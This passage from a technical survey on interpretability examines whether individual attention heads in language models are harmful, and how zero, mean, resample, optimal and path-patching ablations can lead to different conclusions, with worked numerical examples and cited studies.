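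However, the search adapts the whole model to a particular kind of image, much as fine-tuning does. When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the Chinese models on the same 1,000 pairs, the best results on test images from the same dataset ranged from 0.1 points worse to 2.2 points better than those from suppressing heads. Suppressing heads did better than fine-tuning on a second dataset. They don't report the effect of suppressing an equal number of random heads. The search also suppressed a third of the heads at once, so the improvement doesn't show that each of those heads is harmful. Some may matter only because the search suppressed others.

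## The view that harm depends on the other heads and on the input

Some heads may be harmful only because of what other heads do. Suppose a later component works best when a signal in the residual stream has a strength of 1, and two heads each supply a signal of that strength. Together they make the signal too strong, though neither pushes towards a wrong answer. Removing either head corrects the signal, so an experimenter who removes heads one at a time will count two harmful heads. But removing both leaves no signal.

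The ideal strength may also differ between inputs, and then the best head to remove would differ too. If harm often arises this way, a fixed list of harmful heads will be wrong for some inputs and some combinations of heads.

### One gate for every head

Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, adjusted all the heads of a model at once. They multiplied each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1, just before the output projection. A gate of 1 leaves the head intact and a gate of 0 removes it. They froze the model's weights and used gradient descent to find the gates that gave the lowest log loss on a task. Because there is only one gate per head, the fitting takes minutes even for models with billions of parameters.

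A gate near 1 could mean that the model needs the head, or that the head has no effect and nothing moved its gate. To distinguish the two cases, Nam and colleagues added a second term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(G)=-\sum_{(x,y)}\log P(y\mid x;G)\;-\;\lambda\sum_{\ell,h}\sigma^{-1}(G_{\ell,h})$$

Here $G_{\ell,h}$ is the gate of head $h$ in layer $\ell$, and $\sigma^{-1}(g)=\ln\frac{g}{1-g}$ grows with the gate. A positive $\lambda$ therefore pushes gates towards 1, and a negative $\lambda$ towards 0. The researchers kept this push weak so that it determines the gate only where the head hardly affects the answers. They first fitted the gates with $\lambda=0$. Starting from those values, they fitted the gates twice more, once with a positive $\lambda$ to favour keeping heads ($G^+$) and once with a negative $\lambda$ to favour dropping them ($G^-$).

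| Role | $G^+$ (pressure to keep) | $G^-$ (pressure to drop) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | high | high | $G^-$ |
| Interfering | low | low | $1-G^+$ |
| Irrelevant | high | low | $G^+(1-G^-)$ |

A head with gates of 0.95 and 0.10 scores 0.10 for facilitation, 0.05 for interference and 0.86 for irrelevance. An interfering head's gate stays low even under pressure to keep the head.

Nam and colleagues applied the method to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using tasks on syntax, common sense and mathematics. To check the scores, they started from the $G^+$ gates and switched heads fully on or off in order of score. Switching off facilitating heads lowered the log probability of the right answer, switching off irrelevant heads hardly changed it, and switching off interfering heads raised it. These results confirm that the scores describe the heads correctly when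 the other gates have their fitted values. They don't show what removing each head would do in the intact model, where every other head is fully active.

### Roles that change from fit to fit

The researchers repeated every fit with ten random seeds. The proportions of heads in each role were similar across the four models. On syntax, 63.0% of heads were irrelevant and 25.6% facilitating, so at most about 11% could interfere in an average fit. Mathematics required more of the heads, with 52.6% facilitating and 39.0% irrelevant.

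However, the heads that filled each role changed from fit to fit. In the table, the first figure is the percentage of heads that scored at least 0.5 in at least one of the ten fits, and the second is the percentage that did so in all ten.

| Task and role | 1B | 3B | 3B, instruction-tuned | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax, facilitating | 72.1 / 1.2 | 67.9 / 1.5 | 72.8 / 0.7 | 68.5 / 1.4 |
| Syntax, interfering | 57.2 / 0.2 | 51.3 / 0.1 | 56.1 / 0.0 | 59.2 / 0.0 |
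| Common sense, facilitating | 56.6 / 3.9 | 75.4 / 4.5 | 68.2 / 3.0 | 60.3 / 18.7 |
| Common sense, interfering | 41.0 / 0.0 | 52.4 / 0.0 | 55.7 / 0.0 | 22.2 / 0.6 |
| Mathematics, facilitating | 81.1 / 38.3 | 75.1 / 24.6 | 74.4 / 18.3 | 75.0 / 25.3 |
| Mathematics, interfering | 26.0 / 0.4 | 13.8 / 1.3 | 47.2 / 0.1 | 21.2 / 1.0 |

On syntax, more than half of the heads interfered in at least one fit, but almost none did so in every fit. Across all tasks, between 0 and 1.3% of heads always interfered. Both shares depend on the number of fits, since more fits can only raise the share of heads that interfered at least once and lower the share that always did. A head that interfered in nine fits out of ten counts only towards the first share.

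If each fit picked 8% of the heads at random as interfering, about 57% would interfere at least once in ten fits and practically none would interfere every time. The results for syntax look similar. Facilitating heads recur more often than they would by chance. If each fit picked 25.6% of the heads at random as facilitating, only about one head in a million would facilitate in all ten, but around 1% did. A few interfering heads also recur too consistently for chance to explain. In the 3-billion-parameter model, about nine of the 672 heads interfered with mathematics in every fit.

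Nam and colleagues conclude that heads have no fixed roles. They think a model contains several overlapping groups of heads, each sufficient for the task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active. An unstable fitting procedure could also explain the results, because random starting values would then determine the gates of many heads that matter little.

The two readings are hard to separate, because real interactions can themselves make the fit unstable. In the example of the two heads that each supply a signal of strength 1 where the best total is 1, any two gates that add up to 1 give the lowest loss. One fit may end with gates of 0.9 and 0.1, which makes the first head facilitating and the second interfering, and another fit may end with the reverse. The added pressure doesn't favor any of these pairs, because the $\sigma^{-1}$ values of two gates that add up to 1 always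 cancel. The labels would then be arbitrary even though the interaction is real.

The model probably has several solutions if different fits reach the same low loss with different heads, but if some fits end with a higher loss, the procedure has stopped at a worse solution. When Nam and colleagues switched off interfering heads, the removals worked even though the labels varied between fits, which favours the first explanation. But this evidence is convincing only if the removals also work on prompts not used in the fitting.

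A procedure for selecting heads can give stable results even if it needs training itself. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) describes a method that uses trained dictionaries of features to select heads in image models. Retraining the dictionaries for one version of CLIP with new random seeds left the selected heads unchanged. In another model, InternVL, two runs picked the same heads in the shallowest selected layer, but in the deepest, only a quarter of the heads picked by either run were picked by both. InternVL was also the model in which intervening on the selected heads had no effect. According to the paper, unstable selection is a sign that there is no localised group of heads to find.

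On either reading of the gating results, a single fit that labels a head as interfering is weak evidence that it interferes, and Nam and colleagues advise running several fits.

### How later components hide or exaggerate a removal

Interactions also complicate experiments that remove one head at a time. When Wang and colleagues removed the name movers from GPT-2 small, later heads, including the copy-suppression heads, made up for most of the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how common such self-repair is on ordinary text. They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text, then compared the change in the right token's logit with the change in the head's own direct effect:

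$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of models from GPT-2 small to Llama 7B. On average it restored only part of the lost effect, but the amount varied greatly between tokens and sometimes exceeded the original effect. If a head directly added 0.5 to the right token's logit, but removing it raised that logit by 0.1, the self-repair would be 0.6, and the head would look harmful on that token despite its helpful direct effect.

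Self-repair can also make a harmful head look harmless. If a head lowers the right token's logit by 0.5 and later components partly counteract it, removing the head may raise the logit by only 0.2, or not at all. A search that begins with single removals can therefore miss two heads that compensate for each other and do harm only as a pair. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter, for example, built their pairs and triples from the ten heads whose individual removal helped most.

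Part of the repair comes from the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a number $S$ proportional to the stream's length. A head's output tends to point in a similar direction to the rest of the stream, so removing it usually shortens the stream. The model then divides by a smaller number, $S'$, which enlarges all the remaining contributions:

$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

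Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.25 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. Rescaling adds 0.30, while ablating the head removes about 0.26, so the logit rises by about 0.04. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling compensates for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they regard the figure as a rough guide.

Rescaling multiplies the logit margin between every pair of tokens by the same positive factor, so it can't change which token has the highest logit. It can increase the correct token's logit and change the log loss without correcting any answers. An experimenter who sees the correct token's logit rise after removing a head should therefore check whether any answers changed.

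MLPs contribute to self-repair in another way. Suppose a head adds $x$ to a logit, and a later MLP responds to the head by subtracting $0.7x$. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. Rushing and Nanda traced much of this effect to a few neurons, the units of an MLP. In Llama 7B, the neuron that compensated most for one head made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined, although the layer has 11,008 neurons. The neurons that compensated varied with the prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of tokens.

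In this example, no component has to react to the damage, because the subtraction was already there and disappeared with its cause. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much apparent self-repair is of this kind and calls the opposing components counterweights. Removing the MLP's subtraction alone would raise the logit by $0.7x$, so a counterweight will look harmful on any test where the contribution it opposes is correct. The negative name movers in GPT-2 small are an example.

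Other components increase their contribution after a head is removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports this for a backup head in GPT-2 small on the sentences about Mary and John. In the intact model, the head attended to the right name but added only 0.07 to the margin. After the researchers removed the main name movers, it added 0.21. Someone who tested this head only in the intact model would judge it nearly irrelevant.

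The balance between the two kinds of repair can shift as more heads are removed. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), the researchers removed ten heads that retrieve information from the text, one at a time, from a 410-million-parameter Pythia model. The backup heads contributed more with each removal, while copy suppression weakened until, by the tenth, there was almost none left to release. The effect of removing a head thus depends on how many others the experimenter has already removed.

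Rushing and Nanda speculate about why models repair themselves, in what they call the iterative inference hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the residual stream holds a prediction of the next token, and each layer updates it to reduce the remaining error. Several heads can correct the same error, so the first to act leaves less for the others to correct. If that head is removed, a later one corrects the error instead. However, they caution that some self-repair may be a side effect of putting the model into a state that no real input would produce.

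### When the best removal depends on the input

A head that helps with one question may harm the answer to another, even if the other heads stay the same. Nam and colleagues showed that the heads a model needs depend on how a prompt presents a task. They presented each of six simple tasks, such as giving a word's opposite, through either ten examples or a written instruction. Using five of the tasks, they fitted gates that preserved performance in one format and destroyed it in the other, and then tested the gates on the sixth.

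When the sixth task was turning singular nouns into plurals, gates meant to preserve learning from examples lowered accuracy with examples only from 98% to 92%, but lowered accuracy with the written instruction from 98% to 0%. Gates meant to preserve accuracy with the instruction separated the two formats less cleanly, since that accuracy still fell from 98% to 21%. The two formats therefore seem to depend on partly different heads, with an overlap that varies by task.

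Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2025), in *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization*, chose a head to remove for each question. They first zeroed single heads in four layers of four chat models and tested each altered model on 500 competition mathematics problems. Removing one head in the first layer brought accuracy close to zero, while removing a head in layer 15 of a small Qwen model raised accuracy on counting and probability problems by 16%. That gain was the best result among many combinations of heads and subjects, so part of it is probably luck.

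Their method, SPRINT, learns which removals suit which questions. It represents question $i$ by a vector $q_i$ and each removable head $j$ by a vector $v_j$, and turns the distances between them into weights:

$$p_{ij}=\frac{\exp(-\lVert q_i-v_j\rVert^2)}{\sum_{k}\exp(-\lVert q_i-v_k\rVert^2)}$$

For every training question, the researchers know which heads can be removed to get a right answer. Training increases the total weight on those heads by moving their vectors closer to the question's. Suppose three heads lie at squared distances of 0, 1 and 2 from a question, which gives them weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If removing the first or the third leads to the right answer, the total is 0.755 and the loss is −ln 0.755, or about 0.28. A second term pushes apart the vectors of heads whose removal leads to similar results, so that removing the nearest heads produces a variety of answers.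 For a new question, SPRINT removes each of the $N$ nearest heads in turn and generates one answer per removal.

On two sets of mathematics problems, SPRINT did better than sampling $N$ answers from the intact model, and better than removing random heads drawn from a group whose removal had solved many of the training questions. This held for nearly all values of $N$, and the advantage was largest for one to four answers. A question counted as solved if any of the $N$ answers was right, which assumes that someone can recognise the right one. The result for $N=1$ is the most informative because it doesn't depend on this assumption. SPRINT's advantage over removing heads that were good to remove in general suggests that the match between question and head matters. But the comparison covers only mathematics and one model with 1.5 billion parameters.

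The code-completion experiments in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* show that such gains can quickly turn into losses. The researchers used StarCoder2 code models and, for each task, chose which heads to zero by how much they influenced the classifier of attention patterns. The classifier was right 55% to 70% of the time on most tasks, and it relied on different heads for different tasks, such as completing a number and ending a line.

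The table shows roughly how many heads had been zeroed when accuracy collapsed. The classifier associated the patterns of "positive" heads with right answers and the patterns of "negative" heads with wrong answers.

| Model (number of heads) | Task | Positive heads | Negative heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B (720) | Text strings | 200 | 100 |
| 3B (720) | Line endings | 400 | 200 |
| 7B (1,152) | Text strings | 200 | 200 |
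| 7B (1,152) | Line endings | 400 | 400 |

At the collapse, every previously correct answer became wrong, and no wrong answer became correct. When the researchers instead zeroed random heads, or heads that the classifier had hardly used, accuracy declined gradually. If each head contributed separately to accuracy, removing the influential ones should also have changed accuracy gradually. A sudden collapse is easier to explain if, as the paper suggests, the model has alternative ways to do the task and fails once the last of them is gone. Negative heads are also not simply harmful, since removing too many of them from the 3-billion-parameter model destroyed performance sooner than removing positive ones did.

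### Errors without a responsible head

A model can make the same kind of mistake repeatedly without any one head being to blame. Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied a common error in which a model carries out a long calculation correctly except for a single wrong plus or minus sign. In one example, Qwen 2.5 72B gave the determinant of a matrix as 323 when the answer was 83, because it had written one minus instead of a plus. (The determinant is a number computed by adding and subtracting products of the matrix's entries.)

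The researchers fed each model its own faulty solution up to the wrong sign and measured how far the logit of that sign exceeded the logit of the right one. They selected 5 to 12 late attention heads per model, mainly by direct logit attribution, and zeroed them one at a time. They also removed the part of the MLP outputs that favours one sign over the other, first from single layers and then jointly from the five layers that contributed most. As a control, they repeated the joint removal on 40 random sets of five layers. The table shows the average change in the wrong sign's lead for determinants, in logits. The last column gives the number of cases in which joint removal changed the leading sign, with the average for the random sets in brackets.

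| Model (cases) | Strongest head | Strongest MLP layer | Five MLP layers | Random sets | Signs changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B (126) | −0.16 | −0.52 | −1.24 | +0.49 | 22 (5.5) |
| Llama 3.3 70B (192) | −0.03 | −1.79 | −4.25 | −0.67 | 41 (11.5) |
| Mistral Small 24B (142) | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.32 | −0.23 | 11 (4.0) |
| Phi-4 14B (150) | −0.46 | −0.21 | −0.19 | −2.70 | 2 (3.4) |
| Qwen 2.5 72B (147) | −0.17 | −0.46 | −2.52 | −0.42 | 24 (2.1) |

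In Qwen, the strongest head had less than 7% of the effect of the five MLP layers together. Zeroing it corrected none of the 147 errors, and neither did zeroing every head in the same layer at once. Two of Qwen's MLP layers pushed towards a minus whichever sign the model wrote, including a correct plus. This fixed preference resembles those that Zhou and colleagues found for answer labels, but it lies in the MLPs.

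Results from the other models qualify this finding. The figure for Phi's strongest head comes from a separate set of 61 cases, and the effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the test. In direct logit attribution, the same head had contributed more to the wrong sign than any other component they compared, including MLP layers. Removing the five selected layers in Phi also had less effect than removing random ones, so the researchers did not identify a responsible component in that model.

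Gemma is an exception on a second task, integration by parts, a calculus method that introduces a new minus sign at each step. Zeroing its strongest single head reduced the wrong sign's lead by 0.45. Zeroing all the heads that seemed to favour the wrong sign reduced it by 0.80 and changed the sign in 5 of 73 cases. These heads had almost no direct effect on the logits and must have acted through later MLPs. Zeroing the five MLP layers reduced the lead by a similar 0.91, so attention plays a real part in these errors.

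The researchers tested only a few of each model's heads and zeroed them only at the position where the model writes the sign, so they could have missed a head that acts earlier in the calculation. But in Llama and Qwen, removing the MLP layers together changed many signs, while zeroing any tested head changed none, so removing a single head probably would not correct these errors.

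## What different ablation and patching methods remove

Most of the experiments described so far set a head's output to zero. Others replaced it with its average value or with the head's output on another text. These methods remove different things, and two of them can lead to opposite conclusions about the same head.

### A fixed offset and an input-dependent part

The output of head $h$ on an input $x$ is a sum of two vectors:

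$$a_h(x)=\mu_h+\delta_h(x)$$

Here $\mu_h$, the fixed offset, is the head's average output over some reference set of inputs. The remainder, $\delta_h(x)$, depends on the input and averages to zero over the reference set. *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) uses this split to compare the two most common methods. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes $\delta_h(x)$ and keeps the offset. The split also suggests a third intervention, subtracting $\mu_h$ from the head's output, which removes only the offset.

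Suppose the right answer is A on half of a test's items and B on the other half. Without the head, the right answer has a margin of 1 on every item. The head adds 4 towards A on A items and 2 towards A on B items, so its offset is 3 towards A. The input-dependent part is 1 towards A on A items and 1 towards B on B items, so it always favours the right answer.

| Intervention | Margin on A items | Margin on B items | Accuracy | Mean margin |
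|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (head intact) | 5 | −1 | 50% | 2 |
| Zero ablation | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| Mean ablation | 4 | −2 | 50% | 1 |
| Offset removed | 2 | 2 | 100% | 2 |

Zero ablation alone gives a confusing result, because accuracy doubles while the mean margin halves. The other two rows show that accuracy depends only on the offset (50% with it, 100% without) and the mean margin depends only on the input-dependent part (2 with it, 1 without). The offset is therefore harmful and the input-dependent part is useful, so the best repair is to remove only the offset.

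A head that copies false labels from the prompt produces a different pattern. Suppose it adds 2 towards the wrong answer on every item. On a balanced test its offset is zero, and the intact model has a margin of −1 on every item and an accuracy of 0%. Zero and mean ablation both raise accuracy to 100%, while removing the offset changes nothing, so the harm comes from the head's computation. Comparing the interventions distinguishes a harmful bias from a harmful computation, which zero ablation alone can't do.

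The comparison could test some of the earlier explanations. If the biased heads that Zhou and colleagues masked in Llama-2 do harm through a fixed offset, mean ablation over the same items should preserve most of that harm, while subtracting the offset should remove it. Mean ablation should work about as well as zeroing for the GPT-J heads that Halawi and colleagues found.

The example's arithmetic assumes that the two parts act independently of each other and of the rest of the model. The final normalisation and self-repair by later components can both violate this assumption, so an experimenter should run all four conditions rather than infer one from the others.

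### The data behind the mean

The offset depends on the reference set. Suppose the head in the example pushes towards A by an average of only 0.5 on ordinary text. Mean ablation with that average gives margins of 1.5 on A items and 0.5 on B items, and accuracy is 100%. Subtracting the same average from the intact head gives margins of 4.5 and −0.5, and accuracy is 50%. Both results are the reverse of those in the table, although the head and the test are the same.

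*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) states the general rule that mean and resample ablation delete information that varies across the chosen data and preserve information that is constant across it. In the sentences about Mary and John, a name always comes next. If a head helps the model expect a name, that effect is part of the offset, which mean ablation over such sentences leaves in place. This helps researchers study the choice between the two names separately from grammar, but it is a disadvantage if they are looking for a fixed preference, because the method preserves what they want to remove.

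Researchers sometimes need more than one mean to ablate the same heads. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) uses two. To measure performance on tasks with a few examples in the prompt, it replaces each head's output with the head's average output at the last token over 29 tasks. To measure loss on natural text, it uses the head's average output over that kind of text.

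A badly constructed mean can also preserve information about the input that ablation should remove. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, averaged each head's output over 20,000 prompts, separately for each token position, because a head may behave differently at the start and end of a sentence. But their prompts varied in length, so the average at the last position of the longest prompt would have come from that prompt alone, and inserting it there would have changed nothing. They therefore used a single average for all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

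### When zero and mean ablation disagree

Zero ablation needs no reference data, but it assumes that an output of zero is neutral. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect this and reruns its main experiments with mean ablation as a check. Zero would naturally represent "no information" if whole components had been randomly switched off during training. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes that in models not trained this way, zeroing a component usually creates a state unlike any seen in training.

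Zero and mean ablation can still give similar results. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) compares them on the five heads of Llama 3.1 8B that matter most for grade-school mathematics. Performance on that task fell by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation. On simple arithmetic, it fell by 60.2% and 55.4%. The differences between the methods are no larger than the variation between random samples of questions. Mean ablation removes only the part of the heads' output that varies with the input, yet it does nearly as much damage, so most of the heads' benefit must come from that part.

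An informal experiment on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, had the opposite outcome when it was posted online in 2026. The experimenter trained a sparse autoencoder, a type of network, to break the residual stream after layer 12 into thousands of features. One feature responded to the second occurrence of a repeated word or phrase. To find the head that drives this feature, the experimenter removed heads in layer 12 one at a time and ran the model on 2,000 sequences in which a pair of tokens appears and the first token of the pair later appears again. The table shows how the feature's activation changed.

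| Head in layer 12 | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

After seeing the first column, the experimenter had half-written an explanation in which head 3 drives the feature through a simple circuit. After seeing the second, the experimenter concluded that no single head drives it. The feature depends on head 3's offset, not on how the head's output varies between sequences.

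However, the experimenter took the mean over the same sequences, all of which contain a repetition. If head 3 signals "this token has appeared before" about equally strongly each time, the signal is part of the offset, and mean ablation preserves it. Head 3 may therefore still drive the feature. A mean over similar sequences without a repetition would help settle the question. The experiment covers one model and one layer, and it measured a feature rather than the model's answers. It is good evidence that the choice of replacement can decide whether a head appears to matter, but weak evidence about what head 3 does.

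Park and colleagues preferred zero ablation for a practical reason. They studied heads that become active when a model learns to reason step by step, and zeroed groups of about five to ten heads in two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. The three groups were these new reasoning heads, heads used by the original model, and heads involved in answering trivia questions.

In the 7-billion-parameter model, zeroing any of the three groups raised the score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, from 40.0% to 53.3% for the first two groups and to 50.0% for the third. The competition has 30 problems, so the largest gain is four problems. Since three different groups produced similar gains, the result is poor evidence that any one of them is harmful. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, zeroing the trivia heads reduced the score to zero on all four benchmarks.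 A few trivia heads probably do not hold everything the model needs for mathematics. Zeroing them may have removed an offset that later layers depend on. A mean ablation of the same heads could have tested this.

Park and colleagues argue that their problems differ too much in length, content and stage of reasoning to provide a suitable reference set. The thousandth token may fall in the middle of a calculation in one solution and in the final answer in another, so an average of the two represents neither. In a pilot they report, mean ablation also failed to distinguish their groups of heads. Removing either five reasoning heads or five heads of the original model lowered the smaller model's score on another competition from about 60 to about 50.

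The difficulty of choosing a reference set is a good reason to be wary of mean ablation. The pilot is a weaker reason, because a method that finds two groups equally important may be right. Park and colleagues describe zeroing as a deliberately aggressive test of what happens when a group is completely switched off. They treat a large effect only as evidence that the model needs those heads under complete removal, and they leave the other methods to future work.

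### Resample ablation

Resample ablation replaces a head's output on one input with its output on another input drawn at random. In the example with the offset of 3, this gives the same accuracy and mean margin as mean ablation. The methods differ more when a head's outputs on different inputs point in opposite directions.

Suppose a head adds 3 to the right answer's margin on every item, and the margin without the head is 1. If each of two answers is right on half of the items, the head's pushes towards them average to zero, so mean ablation gives a margin of 1 on every item and an accuracy of 100%. Resample ablation gives half of the items an output from an item with the other answer, which lowers their margin to −2, while the other half keep a margin of 4. The mean margin is again 1, but accuracy is only 50%, and the log loss is 1.07 instead of 0.31. *The Hydra Effect* explains that mean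 ablation inserts the average output, whereas resample ablation averages the effects of many different outputs. Resample ablation therefore needs many random draws to give a reliable result.

According to *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), the method became common through causal scrubbing. Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis about how a model works by swapping activations between inputs that should be equivalent if the hypothesis is true. For example, if a head responds only to the last name in a sentence, its output on any other sentence with the same last name should work equally well.

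Resampling treats any output that the head produces on some input as a fair replacement, which avoids values that the head never produces, such as zero. But a realistic output from one head can still be inconsistent with the outputs of all the others. Li and Janson point out that a model's components depend so closely on one another that changing almost any of them creates a combination that no input would produce.

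Choosing the other input deliberately reduces the contradiction. For each sentence about Mary and John, Wang and colleagues built a second sentence with different random names. Copying a head's output from it removes what the head contributes about the names and keeps most of the rest. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend such paired prompts over zero and mean ablation, and distinguish two directions:

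- Noising runs the model on the original prompt and inserts an output from the altered one. It shows which components the model can't do without.
- Denoising runs the model on the altered prompt and inserts an output from the original. It shows which components are enough to restore the behaviour.

Noising and denoising can give different results. If either of two heads is enough to produce the right answer, noising one has no effect because the other still works, but denoising either one restores the answer. Someone who used only noising would conclude that neither head matters.

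Ablation with paired prompts requires two prompts that differ only in the detail under study. The replacement keeps everything the prompts share, so the ablation would not remove a harmful effect that depends on the shared wording. Li and Janson add that constructing the pairs takes human judgement and that some tasks have no suitable pairs. For instance, it is hard to think of a single change that would remove the difficulty from a competition problem and leave everything else as it was.

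### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson wanted to measure how well a model could perform if one component gave it no information about the input. They argue that the usual methods exaggerate the drop in performance because they combine two effects. The first, deletion, is the loss of information the component supplied. The second, spoofing, is the damage done when the replacement gives later layers false or contradictory information.

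Their example is a classifier with two inputs and two labels that relies entirely on one component. If it made the best predictions it could without that component's information, it would give each label a probability of 50%. The loss would be ln 2, or 0.69, which measures what the component contributed. If it instead received the component's output for the other input, it would give the wrong label a probability of 100%, and the loss would be infinite and no longer measure that contribution.

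Optimal ablation replaces the component with the constant that disturbs the model's predictions least:

$$a^*=\arg\min_a\;\mathbb{E}_x\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M(x)\,\|\,M_{h\leftarrow a}(x)\big)$$

Here $M(x)$ is the prediction of the intact model, $M_{h\leftarrow a}(x)$ is its prediction when the constant $a$ replaces the output of head $h$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence between the two. Li and Janson start $a$ at the mean and optimize it by gradient descent. They restrict $a$ to the 64 dimensions of the head's output before the output projection, so it can't write to the residual stream in a direction that the head never uses.

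No replacement that is independent of the input can give a lower average loss than the best constant. Zero and the mean are constants, and resampling picks a constant at random each time, so its average loss can't be lower than the best constant's. The best constant carries no more information about the input than these replacements do, so any additional loss they cause must come from spoofing.

Li and Janson compared the methods on all 144 heads and 12 MLPs of GPT-2 small, using sentences like those about Mary and John. The second column shows the average loss from removing one component. The third shows the loss from optimal ablation relative to the method's loss, for the median component. The last shows how closely the method's ranking of components matched the ranking from paired prompts, where 1 is a perfect match.

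| Replacement | Average loss | Optimal loss as a share of it | Match with paired prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Paired prompt | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For a typical component, spoofing accounts for about nine-tenths of the loss under zero ablation and about two-thirds under mean ablation. Zero ablation also ranks components quite differently from the other methods. This matters for searches that begin by zeroing each head and ranking the results, as Nguyen, Bair and Kolter's does. Zeroing the heads they finally selected did improve accuracy, but a different replacement could have led them to different heads.

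The mean is the best constant to replace a head's output with if the rest of the model responds linearly to the head and the loss is squared error. A head's direct effect on the logits is close to linear, so the mean is a reasonable choice for measuring it. The mean can be a poor choice for effects that pass through later MLPs and attention layers.

Optimal ablation in this form can't reveal a harmful head, because the loss measures distance from the intact model's predictions and no altered model can be closer to those than the intact model is. Li and Janson chose this measure partly for that reason. They note that part of a model can outperform the whole on a task if some components lower performance on that task while improving it on others. A search that selected for right answers would drop those components, and the part it kept would no longer explain how the whole model behaves.

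*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that explain the inner workings of models, instead fits the constant to the right answers. For the head with an offset of 3, the constant that keeps predictions closest to the intact model's pushes about 2.2 towards A. This reproduces the bias, so accuracy stays at 50%. Accuracy rises to 100% with a constant of zero, which gives the right answers the highest probability.

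A constant fitted to the right answers can do more than remove the head. If 90% of the items had the answer A, the best constant would push about 1.6 towards A even if the original head had never favoured A, and the loss would fall because the experimenter had added a useful prior. A gain from a fitted constant is therefore evidence of a harmful head only if the constant doesn't improve the model in some other way.

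Li and Janson acknowledge two further limits. If a component normally conveys exact information, any constant may distort what later layers receive to some extent, so some spoofing remains. The fitted constant may also activate a mechanism that the intact model doesn't use for the task.

The same work shows a drawback of adding noise to a component's input instead of replacing it with a fitted constant. A common way to locate stored facts is to add random noise to the vectors of the words that name a subject, such as "Eiffel Tower", and then see which components can restore the answer. On prompts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, the right answer had an average probability of 30.6%. Noise reduced this to 12.3%, whereas a fitted constant reduced it to 8.7%, so the noise had probably left some information about the subject. Restoring one group of five late attention layers recovered 42.6%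 of the lost probability with the constant, while no group of five recovered more than 20.2% with noise.

### Path patching

The methods above differ in the value that replaces a head's output. Path patching instead restricts where the model uses the replacement. It replaces the head's output only in the input to one chosen component, or only in the final sum that determines the logits. Under Li and Janson's formal definition, replacing a head's whole output is the same as replacing it on every path that leaves the head.

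Suppose a head directly lowers the right answer's margin by 0.5, and a later MLP responds to the head by raising the margin by 0.3. The table shows how removing the head's output from different paths changes the margin.

| Path with the head's output removed | Change in margin |
|---|---|
| To the logits only | +0.5 |
| To the MLP only | −0.3 |
| Both | +0.2 |

A head can be harmful on one path and helpful on another, and ordinary ablation measures only the total effect. Wang and colleagues used path patching to show that the negative name movers in GPT-2 small act directly on the logits, and McDougall and colleagues used it to trace these heads' suppression back to the name movers.

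Path patching assumes that the effect of changing one path is meaningful when the others are held fixed. The model then receives two versions of the same head's output at once, which never happens in normal use. In the example, the effects of the two paths add up exactly, but in a real model they need not, because later components respond non-linearly. The experimenter must also choose a replacement value, so all the earlier questions about zero, means and other prompts still apply.

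That choice matters more when a researcher patches many paths at once. To test a proposed circuit, researchers keep its paths intact, ablate all the others, and check whether the model still makes the same predictions. Li and Janson tested the circuit that Wang and colleagues had worked out by hand for the Mary and John sentences. With mean, resample or paired-prompt ablation, an automated search found circuits that were no larger than the hand-made one but had 84% to 85% less loss. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss. Much of the hand-made circuit's apparent failure may therefore have come from misleading values on the paths outside it.

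A researcher can also patch something narrower than a path by replacing only one direction within a component's output. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* cites evidence that such a patch can change behaviour by activating a dormant pathway rather than the one the model normally uses. A successful patch therefore shows that the model can produce the behaviour this way, but the model may not normally do so.

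### A stress test of one head's role

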